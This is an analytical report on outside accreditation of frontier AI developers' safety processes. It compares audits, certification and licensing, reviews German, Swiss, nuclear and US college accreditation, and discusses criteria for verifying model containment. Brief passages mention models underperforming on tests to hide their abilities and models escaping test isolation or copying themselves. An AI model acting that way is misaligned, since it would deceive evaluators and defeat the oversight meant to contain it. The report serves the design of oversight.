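# Third-party accreditation of AI developers' safety processes

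## What accreditation is and how it works

Accreditation is a formal decision by an outside body that an organization meets stated criteria. It usually lasts a fixed number of years, often with conditions, and lapses unless the organization earns it again. Universities and hospitals are commonly accredited. Lawmakers and researchers now propose similar outside checks for frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models.

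At present, these companies mostly vouch for their own safety processes. A frontier developer typically publishes a safety framework that describes how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. The company writes the framework, can change it, and mostly judges for itself whether it has followed it. Outsiders have little information with which to check that judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it does so under a contract whose terms rarely become public, and it can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what gets published. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and places the best current practice on the lowest, where assessors still take much of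 what the company tells them on trust.

Several of the paper's authors work at organizations that test AI models or could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the conflict of interest they describe is clear without relying on their judgment. A company that competes on speed and market share also decides when its own model is too risky to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to test less or sign off early. Publishing more would only partly help. Developers withhold some details of how a model might assist with chemical or biological weapons because those details would also help attackers, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Someone therefore has to review the confidential evidence on behalf of those who can't.

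### Audits, certificates, licences and model tests

Four other kinds of check or permission are easy to confuse with accreditation.

An audit is an examination of evidence against criteria. It ends in a report, and no decision has to follow. For example, a clothing chain may audit a supplier by sending inspectors to its factory, then keep the supplier, drop it or do nothing. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, published by the international standards organizations ISO and IEC, requires the criteria to exist before the audit starts, since otherwise the auditor can't know what information to collect.

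In certification, an outside body states in writing that a product, a system or a management process conforms to a standard. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives a common example, ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. If a software company has a 27001 certificate, a certifier has examined how the company protects its data and found that its arrangements match the standard. The certificate is an assurance but, as ISO/IEC point out, is not by itself a legal guarantee.

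A licence is permission from the state to do something that is illegal without it, such as practising medicine. Accreditation usually lacks that force. American college accreditors have no legal control over colleges, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *History and Context of Accreditation in the United States*. Their decisions matter financially because since 1965 Congress has relied on them to vouch for the quality of the colleges at which students may use federal aid. Hospitals have a similar arrangement with Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older people. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2025), a hospital can choose either inspection by a state agency or accreditation by a private body that the government has approved, and Medicare treats accredited hospitals as meeting its requirements. So voluntary accreditation can matter a great deal if somebody with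 money or legal power relies on it. An AI developer could simply do without accreditation unless a law, a large customer or an insurer relied on it.

A model evaluation measures what one AI model can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have run such tests on new models before release.

Whether any of these checks counts as an outside check depends on who controls the people doing it. ISO/IEC call an assessment "first-party" if the organization being assessed does it, "second-party" if someone with a user's interest does it, such as a buyer, and "third-party" if the assessor is independent of the organization and has no user's interest. Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties. A consultant who works on an organization's behalf and under its control does first-party work, even if the consultant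 belongs to another firm. A contractor whom an AI developer hires and directs to attack its own model would therefore be a first party.

ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation. Verification confirms a claim about a past event, for instance that a developer ran a particular test before releasing a model. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, for instance that the model's safeguards will hold once millions of people try to get around them. Developers will want credit for both kinds of claim, but evidence about the past is much easier to collect.

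### Two meanings of "accreditation"

People who work in this field use "accreditation" in two ways. It can mean assessing products, or the organizations that provide them, against a set of criteria, or it can mean assessing whether the assessors are competent and impartial. *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a survey of 11 schemes by the consultancy PUBLIC for the British communications regulator Ofcom, found both meanings in use. ISO/IEC allow only the second, so they would call an accredited hospital "certified".

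The ISO usage makes sense as part of a chain. At the bottom is the software company with the 27001 certificate, which a certification body issued after auditing the company. That body follows another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI's *Conformity assessment. Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* explains that this standard covers the competence, consistency and impartiality of anyone who certifies management systems. A body that certifies products follows ISO/IEC 17065 instead. ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, fits into the same chain.

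An accreditation body examines whether the certifier is fit to do the job. The standard for accreditation bodies is ISO/IEC 17011. Its current edition, *Conformity assessment* (2017), allows an accreditation body to grant, maintain, extend, reduce, suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation. ANSI's *Overview of ISO/IEC 17011* describes how one American accreditation body, ANAB, assesses laboratories, product certifiers and management-system certifiers.

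Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass recognize one another's work across borders. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has run this arrangement since 1 January 2026, in place of two older organizations.

The accreditation body has approved the certifier, and the certifier has approved the software company's way of managing security. The accreditation body makes no decision about the company itself, so a reader who sees "accredited" beside the company's certificate can easily overestimate what has been found about the company.

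Universities and hospitals have two layers as well, under other names. The U.S. Department of Education monitors college accreditors and requires them to reapply for recognition at least every five years. The Californian law and the federal FRONTIER bill on AI verifiers also have a government approve private assessors, which they call independent verification organizations. Calling this approval "licensing" or "designation" is clearer and reserves "accreditation" for the decision about the developer.

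### The procedure, step by step

The accrediting body first needs criteria. American college accreditors write theirs together with the colleges. Criteria can be detailed rules, which an assessor checks off, or broad principles, which require more judgment. PUBLIC advised Ofcom to prefer principles where possible, because detailed rules go out of date as a fast-moving technology changes. It also found that schemes run wholly by third parties tend to rely on rules. The advice is informed opinion based on only seven weeks of desk research.

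The applicant then writes a self-assessment report, which universities call a self-study, on how well it meets each criterion, with supporting evidence. Although accreditation is meant to replace self-judgement, the report is useful because the applicant knows where the evidence is, and written claims give the assessor something definite to test.

Assessors then conduct a document review, in which they read the report and its supporting records and work out what else they need to see. In the ISO procedure, this review comes before the assessment itself.

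During the site visit, assessors check the organization's practices firsthand. College accreditors send a team that includes academics, administrators, practitioners and members of the public, according to CHEA (2024), the American council on college accreditation. Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic computer security that PUBLIC examined, has two versions that show what this step adds. In the ordinary version, an organization assesses itself, its board confirms the answers and an outside assessor approves them. Cyber Essentials Plus requires the same self-assessment, and then a licensed certification body carries out a technical audit on site. An organization that wrongly believed its machines were up to date could honestly pass the ordinary version, but it would find Plus harder to pass.

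After the visit, the assessors write a report, often with a recommendation, and the applicant can comment on it. When accreditors of colleges apply for recognition, the U.S. Department of Education asks them to include colleges' replies to visit reports among the documents they submit. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to have the same opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards to stop them from using it to soften the conclusions. Preventing this will be hard where the assessor knows the technology less well than the company does.

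According to CHEA's *What is Accreditation?*, visitors in American higher education then report to a commission of academics and professionals, which reviews the evidence and the recommendation and makes its own judgement. Germany goes further and gives the assessment and the decision to separate organizations.

An accreditor can grant accreditation, refuse it, or grant it with conditions. Each condition names a defect that the organization must fix by a set date to keep its accreditation. For example, an accreditor might find that a developer's testing is sound but that too many employees can copy its most capable model, and give the company six months to restrict access.

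While an accreditation is valid, the accreditor monitors the organization through surveillance, a series of smaller checks between full assessments. Management-system certificates usually follow a three-year cycle, as set out by IAS (2021), an American accreditation body. The certifier makes its initial audit in two stages, returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years, and audits again in the third year before the certificate expires. If the holder stops meeting the requirements, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

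The Joint Commission, a large American accreditor, also conducts a full survey of each hospital it accredits every three years. Hospitals can ask for contact between surveys, which can include one eight-hour visit under a Joint Commission programme (Joint Commission, 2026). The hospital chooses the topics or discusses its plans for correcting earlier faults, so the visit is closer to advice than to surveillance.

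The accreditation expires at the end of the period. To renew it, the organization goes through another full assessment, in which the assessors can also look at what happened to the defects they found before.

### Assessing an organization and testing a model

An accreditor of frontier developers would have to examine their safety processes, meaning what each company does to reduce risk, regardless of what its framework promises. These processes include testing models for dangerous abilities, containing them (limiting what they can reach during training, testing and internal use), protecting them against theft and tampering, and monitoring how people use them and how they behave in use. At various points, someone in the company also decides whether to continue training or to release a model, with or without the safety team's agreement.

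Testing one model covers only part of this. Such tests are useful, and Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that the developers then fixed before release. But a test can't show whether the company would have delayed the release if the fix had taken three months, or who could have stolen the model. The results also don't carry over to the company's next model. Similarly, a laboratory can establish that one batch of a drug is pure, but the purity of the next batch depends on how the factory makes it.

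Two features of AI widen the gap. Companies may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so a test tied to public release will miss anything that goes wrong during internal use. A model may also perform below its real ability during a test. An assessor who sees only the score has no good way to notice this, but one who can examine the model's internals and training process can at least look for evidence of it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to both, as well as to governance records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, and staff for interviews.

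Model tests are still necessary when an accreditor assesses the organization. A developer might have a well-staffed safety committee, careful minutes and a clear chain of authority, and still use tests that miss a dangerous ability. The weakest organizational assessments would not catch this, because they cover the committee and the minutes but not the tests. To find the problem, an accreditor would have to examine the tests closely and probably repeat some of them.

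### Five questions of design

Two schemes can both be called "accreditation" but differ in nearly everything that determines whether passing means much. Five questions cover the differences.

1. What do the criteria ask for? A developer can satisfy one kind of criterion by producing a written procedure for testing its models. Another kind requires evidence that the procedure works.
2. What outcomes are possible? If the only alternative to a clean pass is refusal, an accreditor that finds a serious but fixable defect has two bad choices.
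3. How long does the decision last? Three years is normal for management-system certificates and hospital surveys. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the system keeps changing.
4. Who decides? The people who spent a week with the applicant know the most about it. They may also have come to like it, or have a reason to want to be invited back.
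5. Who selects and pays the assessor? In many schemes the applicant does both, and it can then look for an assessor who will go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent that, as well as waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

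## Separating the body that recommends from the body that decides

The people who examine an organization can decide whether it passes, or they can hand their report to another body that decides. Germany has used both arrangements for its universities and switched from one to the other on a known date, so it is a good case for studying the effect of separating the two roles.

### The German system

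Until the end of 2017, a university hired an accreditation agency, which sent a panel of experts and then decided whether to accredit the degree programme. A national body, the Akkreditierungsrat (Accreditation Council), only monitored the agencies. Since 2018 the Council has made the decisions and the agencies have carried out the assessments, as ACQUIN (2025), one of the agencies, describes.

The change began when a private university of applied sciences in North Rhine-Westphalia sued after an agency refused to accredit some of its programmes. The case reached the Federal Constitutional Court. According to the headnote of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Beschluss des Ersten Senats vom 17. Februar 2016* (2016), file number 1 BvL 8/10, academic freedom doesn't rule out quality checks on degree courses, but a legislature may not leave the essential decisions about accreditation largely to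 others. A government answer to the Landtag Schleswig-Holstein, a state parliament, lists the criteria, procedure and organization of accreditation as matters the legislature has to settle itself.

The court objected to a gap in the law. In its headnote, it didn't accuse the agencies of leniency or require one body to recommend and another to decide. The sixteen German states chose that division themselves, in an interstate treaty that took effect on 1 January 2018. In their official explanations of the new rules, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (2020) describes the treaty as the states' response to the court, and Thüringen adds that it was also meant to make decisions more consistent.

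A university still picks and pays its agency, now from eleven that the Council has admitted. The Kultusministerkonferenz's *Musterrechtsverordnung gemäß Artikel 4 Absätze 1* (2024), a model regulation that the states' education ministers agreed on, distinguishes formal criteria from academic ones. The agency checks the formal criteria, such as the correct use of credit points. For the academic criteria, it organizes a panel with at least two professors, someone who works in the field and a student. The panel reads the university's self-assessment report, usually visits, and writes an assessment that can propose conditions. The university then sends the finished report to the Council with its application.

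Accreditation lasts eight years, and a university normally has twelve months to meet a condition. Most conditions are fairly mundane. In the Akkreditierungsrat's first two years under the new law, 38% concerned formal criteria, and half of those were about how a programme divides its teaching into modules, according to its interim review, *Zwischenbilanz* (2020). Universities often let their module descriptions fall behind what they taught. The other 62% were academic, and most of those required a more coherent curriculum or better delivery of it. After one session, the Akkreditierungsrat announced that it intended to withdraw accreditation from two programmes because their universities had not met their conditions.

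There are two exceptions to the division of roles. The first lets a university seek accreditation for its internal quality system and, if successful, accredit its own programmes for eight years. The second is "alternative procedures", which let universities try other forms of quality assurance. ENQA, the European association of quality assurance agencies, found in its review of the Council that the Council itself acts as the agency throughout these procedures. By January 2025, about 30% of German universities had taken one of these two routes. An AI accreditor could follow the first by approving a developer's process for judging models and then letting the developer judge each new model itself, but one body would then again both examine and decide.

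### How often the Council departs from the experts

If the Council intends to depart from the agency's or panel's proposal, it lets the university comment before making its final decision. The Akkreditierungsrat's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2025), mentions departures in "some" applications but gives no number.

Surveys of universities give a rough idea of how often the Akkreditierungsrat departs from a recommendation by adding or removing at least one condition. Such a change is usually much less than a reversal. The Akkreditierungsrat (2025) asked universities about its 2024 decisions, and 72 replied. About 68% skipped the question on departures because it didn't apply to them, so roughly a third had experienced one. In the previous survey, which covered 2022 and 2023, about 45% had, based on figures in Akkreditierungsrat (2024). Some universities had several applications,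 so the rate per application is probably lower.

According to the interim review, the Council had completed its decisions on 349 programmes by the end of 2019 and was waiting for universities' comments on about 50 more. The Council asks for comments when it plans to depart from the experts' recommendations, so it had planned to do so for at least one programme in eight. Departures are routine by this measure and the earlier ones.

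Most universities that had experienced a departure thought the Council had explained it well, 95% in the earlier survey and 78% in the later one. The drop amounts to about four universities, because only twenty-odd answered each time.

The Council refused only four of the 765 applications it dealt with in 2024, including those it considered a second time. Some weak applicants may have fixed their programmes or given up before they reached the Council. Even so, the second stage mostly adjusts conditions and seldom changes who passes.

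### Three other ways to divide the work

Switzerland also has an Accreditation Council that decides and agencies that assess, but it accredits whole universities, whereas Germany mostly accredits programmes. An institution needs this accreditation, which lasts seven years, to call itself a university. The Swiss Agency of Accreditation and Quality Assurance (AAQ) usually does the assessment, although the Council can recognize other agencies. The agency appoints a panel, obtains the university's response to the panel's report, and proposes a decision to the Council.

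Swiss law places AAQ under the Council, so the two bodies are closer than their German counterparts. According to the Schweizerische Hochschulkonferenz, which coordinates higher education policy, the authorities asked the Council and AAQ to propose a simpler way to renew accreditations, based on seven years of experience. The Swiss arrangement avoids some of the friction between an agency and a distant decision-maker, but the Council may find it awkward to conclude that an agency it oversees did poor work.

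After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which, among other things, assesses how plants train their operators and technicians. An INPO team, which includes people from other plants, examines a plant's training and writes a report. The plant's managers then appear before the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which questions them and can renew a programme's accreditation, withdraw it or put the programme on probation. INPO convenes and supports the Board, but the Board makes its own decisions, and most members who sit on a case come from outside the nuclear industry.

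The hearing gives the Board evidence that a report can't, because a training manager who doesn't understand his own plant's test results will have trouble hiding it from five people who ask him about them. The industry also had unusual reasons to be strict with itself. Another accident at any plant could have closed all of them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which accepts accreditation as a way of meeting its training rule, could intervene if the industry's system failed. But INPO keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the Board disagrees with a team.

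The mildest version of this separation is in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires a certifier of management systems to have someone who did not carry out the audit make the decision. That person must check that the auditors supplied enough information and that the client has dealt properly with any serious failing. But the auditors and the decision-maker can work for the same firm, which the client chooses and pays. The rule can therefore protect against one careless or overfriendly auditor, but it offers little protection if the whole firm is anxious to keep the client.

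### The argument for a distant decider

The case for separation has three premises:

1. People who work closely with an applicant, or hope for more work from it, judge it too leniently.
2. A decider without those ties will resist this leniency.
3. A single decider who sees every case will treat like cases alike.

The German figures don't clearly support the premise about leniency. In a sample from the old system, when agencies made their own decisions, 84% of accredited programmes had conditions, which doesn't look lenient. Agencies may have used conditions to avoid refusing programmes that deserved refusal, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they did.

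Under the new system, the Council attached conditions to only 31% of programmes. The states had asked for fewer conditions and wanted universities to correct faults during the assessment, before the report reached the Council. Faults corrected in time no longer appear in the count, so the low figure doesn't show that the Council was more lenient than the agencies had been.

The Council's treatment of the experts' proposals is better evidence on the second premise. The Council corrected the experts in both directions, rejecting a number of the conditions they proposed and adding about as many of its own. If the experts had mostly been too lenient, a stricter deciding body should have added many more conditions than it removed.

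That pattern fits the third premise better, since inconsistent assessors make both kinds of mistake. Under the old system, one agency attached conditions to 57% of programmes and another to 95%, a gap of 38 percentage points. Differences between the programmes may explain some of the gap, but universities could also choose a less demanding agency. Under the new system, between 55% and 80% of applications arrived without proposed conditions, depending on the agency, a gap of 25 points.

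These figures describe what agencies proposed, so the gap narrowed before the Council made any decision. The agencies may have adjusted their proposals to what they expected the Council to accept, but the reform also introduced new national criteria and a standard report form, and either could have had the same effect. The Council called its analysis preliminary. There is therefore some evidence that having a single body decide makes treatment more equal, but very little that it makes treatment stricter.

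### When a second look adds information

One objection is that the deciding body sees only written documents. The German Council's workload shows how serious this problem can be. At a two-day meeting in March 2024, it decided on 219 applications covering more than 500 programmes. If the members had discussed the applications one by one for eight hours a day, they would have had a little over four minutes for each. The members are unpaid and rely on an office with the equivalent of about 21 full-time staff to prepare the cases. They can notice that a report contradicts itself or is harsher than similar reports, but not that the panel failed to write something down.

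How much a second stage helps depends on how often it catches what the first stage missed. The share of unfit applicants that both stages pass is

P(both pass) = P(assessors pass) × P(decider passes, given that the assessors passed).

Suppose assessors wrongly pass 20% of unfit applicants, and a decider who examined the applicants afresh would also pass 20%. If the decider has independent evidence and both must approve, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unfit applicants get through. If the decider relies wholly on the assessors' report, it passes everyone they passed, so 20% still get through. These numbers are illustrative.

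| How the second stage works | Unfit applicants who are accredited |
|---|---|
| The decider has independent evidence and both stages must approve | 4% |
| As above, but applicants hid the fault from both stages in half of the cases that the assessors got wrong | 12% |
| As in the first row, but the decider also overturns one in ten of the assessors' correct refusals | 12% |
| The decider examines a quarter of cases afresh and accepts the report in the rest | 16% |
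| The decider always accepts the report | 20% |

The row on overturned refusals matters because a second stage is an additional safeguard only if it can't admit an applicant whom the first stage rightly rejected. In this example, assessors correctly reject 80% of unfit applicants, so a decider who reverses even a tenth of those refusals lets in another 8% of unfit applicants. Using two independent stages that can each refuse also means rejecting more fit applicants. If each stage wrongly rejects 10% of them, 19% will fail at one stage or the other.

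A second review adds information when the decider can learn something the assessors didn't know or didn't report. The nuclear board does this by questioning managers. The German Council can compare reports from every agency, which no single panel can do. It also hears from the university when it plans to depart from a panel's recommendation, but the university wants a milder decision. A decider that heard only from the applicant would probably become more lenient over time.

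Splitting the work between two bodies can also make it unclear who is responsible. If an accredited organization fails, the assessors can say they didn't make the decision, and the body that did can say it relied on the assessors. The German system had a modest version of this problem. Responsibility for following up conditions had passed to the Council, but EQAR (2021), the European register of quality assurance agencies, found the interaction between ACQUIN and the Council on this part of the procedure "not always clear". The second stage also causes delay. EQAR (2022) noted that the Council was short of staff and had to prioritize first accreditations over renewals. Waiting times rose again in 2024, especially for renewals.

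### What separation protected in the ACICS case

Even a well-informed deciding body may answer to someone with an interest in the result. Within six years, the federal government withdrew, restored and again withdrew its recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), an American accreditor.

A college's access to federal student aid depends on its accreditor being recognised by the U.S. Department of Education. When an accreditor applies for recognition, department staff analyse the application. An eighteen-member advisory committee, appointed by the Secretary of Education and the two houses of Congress, then hears the case in public and makes a recommendation. A senior department official decides, and the accreditor can appeal to the Secretary.

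ACICS had accredited campuses of Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, two large for-profit chains that collapsed in 2015 and 2016 amid allegations that they had misled students. In June 2016 the staff and the committee both recommended that the department stop recognizing ACICS. The senior official withdrew recognition in September, and Secretary John King rejected ACICS's appeal in December, in the last weeks of the Obama administration.

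ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge sent the case back because the department had failed to consider evidence that ACICS had submitted. The new Secretary, Betsy DeVos, restored its recognition in April while the department reconsidered the case. By then, career staff had drafted an analysis of a separate, new application, finding that ACICS fell short on 57 of 93 criteria. But a senior official recommended that ACICS keep its recognition, and DeVos agreed in November. The advisory committee played no part in this second review.

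In 2020 reporters visited a South Dakota university that ACICS had accredited and found no sign of students or teachers. The committee again recommended withdrawing ACICS's recognition in March 2021. Under the Biden administration, a senior official withdrew it that June, and the department rejected the final appeal in August 2022.

The separation protected ACICS's right to a fair hearing. The judge's objection was valid, since a decision that ignores part of the evidence isn't a proper one. The separation also protected the record, because the committee voted in public. Anyone could see that it recommended withdrawal both times and that the department kept ACICS between the two votes despite the first. The separation did much less for students, who could continue to spend federal aid at ACICS-accredited colleges for most of the six years after the first recommendation.

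The official who recommended the restoration gave detailed written reasons, so politics alone may not explain it. But each change in the outcome followed a change of administration, while the committee's advice stayed the same. The department didn't have to follow that advice, and in 2018 it didn't even have to ask for it.

The German Council is harder for any one government to capture. Its voting members in 2024 were eight professors, a representative of the university rectors, four state officials, five people from business, unions and public employers, two students and two academics from abroad. A representative of the agencies could advise but not vote. Sixteen states share the public funding, and universities' fees supply much of the rest. A new government in one state could replace an official or two but would still be far from controlling the decisions.

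### Who could decide on AI developers

The simplest option would be to have a second person or committee inside the assessing firm make the decision, as in ISO/IEC 17021-1. This would be quick, and few people would need to see confidential material, but the developer would still have influence over the firm.

Developers could instead set up a joint board like the nuclear industry's, with a majority of outsiders. Developers have the expertise, and a disaster at one company could lead to regulation of all of them. But American utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so one plant gained little when another had to stop and retrain its staff. AI developers compete directly, and a board with members from rival companies might be too harsh on a competitor or too gentle on everyone. The utilities also had a regulator that could shut a plant. AI developers have no comparable federal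 regulator, and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, names no body to decide whether they comply.

If the deciding body were part of the government, its decisions could have legal force. In the United States, the natural candidate is the Commerce Department's testing center, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its recent history shows that being formally outside the White House may offer little protection.

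In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director within days of his appointment. In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

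The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) cited two former government officials, who asked for anonymity, as saying that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent head, and its annual budget was $10 million. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

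These accounts show that the White House can decide who leads the center, whom its staff report to and whether the public sees its findings, though none shows that anyone changed a test result. If the center accredited developers, an administration could use these powers to press it to pass or fail a particular company. It could want either result. The officials who sought more control cited national security, and some in the administration attributed the director's removal to the administration's feud with his former employer, the AI developer Anthropic.

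Having the center recommend and someone else decide wouldn't solve this by itself, because the government already works roughly that way. When the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the center appears to have tested one of them only days before that model went offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) describes the decision as a contest among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the center's evaluations seem to have had little influence. No official had a legal duty to listen to the center. Because it had stopped publishing assessments, outsiders couldn't compare its advice with the outcome, as they could with the committee's votes on ACICS.

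A public decider for AI would therefore need protections that the testing center lacks. The law could give its members fixed terms and staggered appointments, and fund it from more than one source. The law could also require the decider to obtain the assessors' recommendation before every decision and to give written reasons whenever it departs from that recommendation. Using private verifiers, as the FRONTIER bill proposes, would keep officials further from each decision about a developer but still let them influence who makes it.

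To gather its own evidence, the deciding body would also need the right to question the developer's safety staff without their managers present and to order a repeat of any test that looks doubtful. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it could spend days on each case, whereas the German Council has minutes. Publishing its reasons would be harder, since some findings about biological or cyber risks would help attackers. It could publish the assessors' recommendation, the decision and any conditions in general terms, and give the full record to a legislative committee or court entitled to see it.

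## Documenting a safety process and verifying it

An accreditation's value depends on what its criteria require. For any safety control, a criterion can require that the developer has a written procedure, that the procedure would be adequate if followed, that staff follow it, or that the control works. Each requirement needs different evidence, and a developer can easily meet one and fail another.

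For example, developers test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by letting it attack practice targets inside a test environment. One control is to isolate that environment from the internet so that the model can't attack a real company.

### Four kinds of criterion

A documentation criterion requires a written procedure for isolating the model. The evidence is the document, with a date, the name of the person responsible and perhaps a manager's signature. An assessor can check this in an afternoon without visiting the developer. A one-line instruction to disconnect the model before each test would probably meet the criterion.

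An adequacy criterion requires that the procedure would keep the model isolated if everyone followed it. To judge this, the assessor needs an estimate of what the model can do, a plan of the test environment and a list of everything that connects to it. People who understand both networks and AI models have to look for gaps. They would ask what happens if one barrier fails, whether anyone would notice, and who could stop the test at night. ISO/IEC calls this validation, and two competent experts can disagree about it.

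A compliance criterion requires that staff follow the procedure. Assessors check this by looking at how the environment was set up for real tests, who approved any exceptions, and what the engineers say in interviews. It matters a lot who picks the tests, because a developer will offer its tidiest ones. Even a random sample can miss occasional lapses. If staff skip the isolation step in 5% of tests, an assessor who examines 20 tests at random has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95²⁰). It takes about 60 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

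An effectiveness criterion requires that the isolation holds. The best evidence is a serious attempt to defeat it, in which specialists or a supervised, capable model try to escape while the assessor watches whether anyone raises the alarm. Records of past incidents and near misses also count. Even after 300 attempts without an escape, a true failure rate of 1% per attempt is still just about compatible with the evidence, and a developer running 10,000 tests a year at that rate would have around 100 escapes. The calculation also assumes that future models will resemble the ones in the trial, although developers are working hard to make them different.

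Whether a safety process is documented, adequate and followed matters as well as whether it is effective. A careful engineer might isolate every model properly without a written procedure, but the isolation would work only until she changed jobs. Staff might also follow an inadequate procedure exactly for years without an incident because no model was yet capable enough to exploit the gap. A test of the isolation shows how well it worked this month, and an adequate procedure that staff follow is a reason to expect the same next month.

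### Where existing criteria fall

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to manage its AI. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, Davies describes it as a template with high-level requirements. It applies to organizations that produce or use AI products, so a bank with a chatbot and a frontier developer can both be certified to it.

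The standard has ten clauses and is structured much like ISO/IEC 27001, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 requirements explained*. ISO/IEC's catalogue summary, *Information technology* (2023), lists what an organization must do: assess its risks and the impact of its AI systems, keep documents, monitor performance, audit itself, have management review the results, and correct what went wrong.

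An annex contains 38 controls under nine objectives. Mohandas explains in a blog post for the group Women in CyberSecurity that organizations don't have to adopt all of them. But they must write a Statement of Applicability that justifies including or excluding each one.

A developer that wanted the certificate would first decide whether a model escaping from a test is a risk that needs a control. If so, it would choose the control, write it down and check it from time to time, and the certifier would look for evidence of these steps. Certification covers compliance as well as documentation, so a developer that planned internal audits but never carried them out would fail to conform, however good its policy was. But the standard mostly leaves the developer to judge whether its controls are adequate and effective, and it has no rule on how strong the isolation must be for a model that can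 break into well-defended networks. A good certifier could still question a Statement of Applicability that left out an obvious control.

Another possible criterion is whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

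To check compliance, the assessor compares what the company promised with what it did. If the company promised to isolate every model during cyber tests, a single test with an open connection is a breach, but if it promised to isolate models "where appropriate", almost no test would be. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use similarly vague phrases, such as "may consider", for important actions like pausing development. Judging developers on compliance alone therefore favours those that promise little, or that rewrite a promise before they would have to break it. The FRONTIER bill in Congress distinguishes compliance from adequacy, which at least makes the problem visible.

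Even outside reviews can be limited to checking compliance. In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic committed to a third-party review roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer on those terms could confirm that staff had completed every step of a test without assessing whether the test was any good.

### What the graded frameworks promise

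Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the twelve companies that had published frameworks following a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria that they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total.

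A researcher scored each company on each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two more researchers reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The team published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so anyone who disagrees with a score can see the basis for it.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria describe what mature industries do after decades of practice, and the researchers call them aspirational, so these figures are not marks for safety. The scores also date from before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

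The companies varied widely in their commitments to outside verification:

- On external audit, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic scored 75%. OpenAI scored 50%, because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it followed the framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%.
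- Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive way for outsiders to verify that their containment was strong enough, and each earned just 25% for it. Containment here means the security that stops people from stealing a model and stops the model from copying itself elsewhere.
- All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

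Internal checks were no stronger, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, but its marks need some caution because, as the paper discloses, SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grading applies a documentation standard. A company could promise third-party audits, hire auditors who lack the expertise, and keep its high score, while one with excellent isolation that it never described in public could score badly. The ranking also changes when graders look beyond the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which rates more of what companies do, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but gave Meta 5% instead of 21%. The projects used different criteria, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but Meta clearly looked better on its framework than on the wider evidence.

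On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the paper treats as leaders in AI capability. The leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies. Another explanation in the paper is that ambitious promises are easier to publish when there is less pressure to carry them out.

### The case that minimal criteria only document

If the criteria are minimal and applicants assess themselves, nearly every applicant passes. Each applicant chooses its own evidence, so it presents whatever looks best. Minimal criteria also tend to cover things that every organization can produce, such as a policy, a committee and a training course. If a careless developer would pass as well as a careful one, an outsider can't tell from a pass which kind a developer is.

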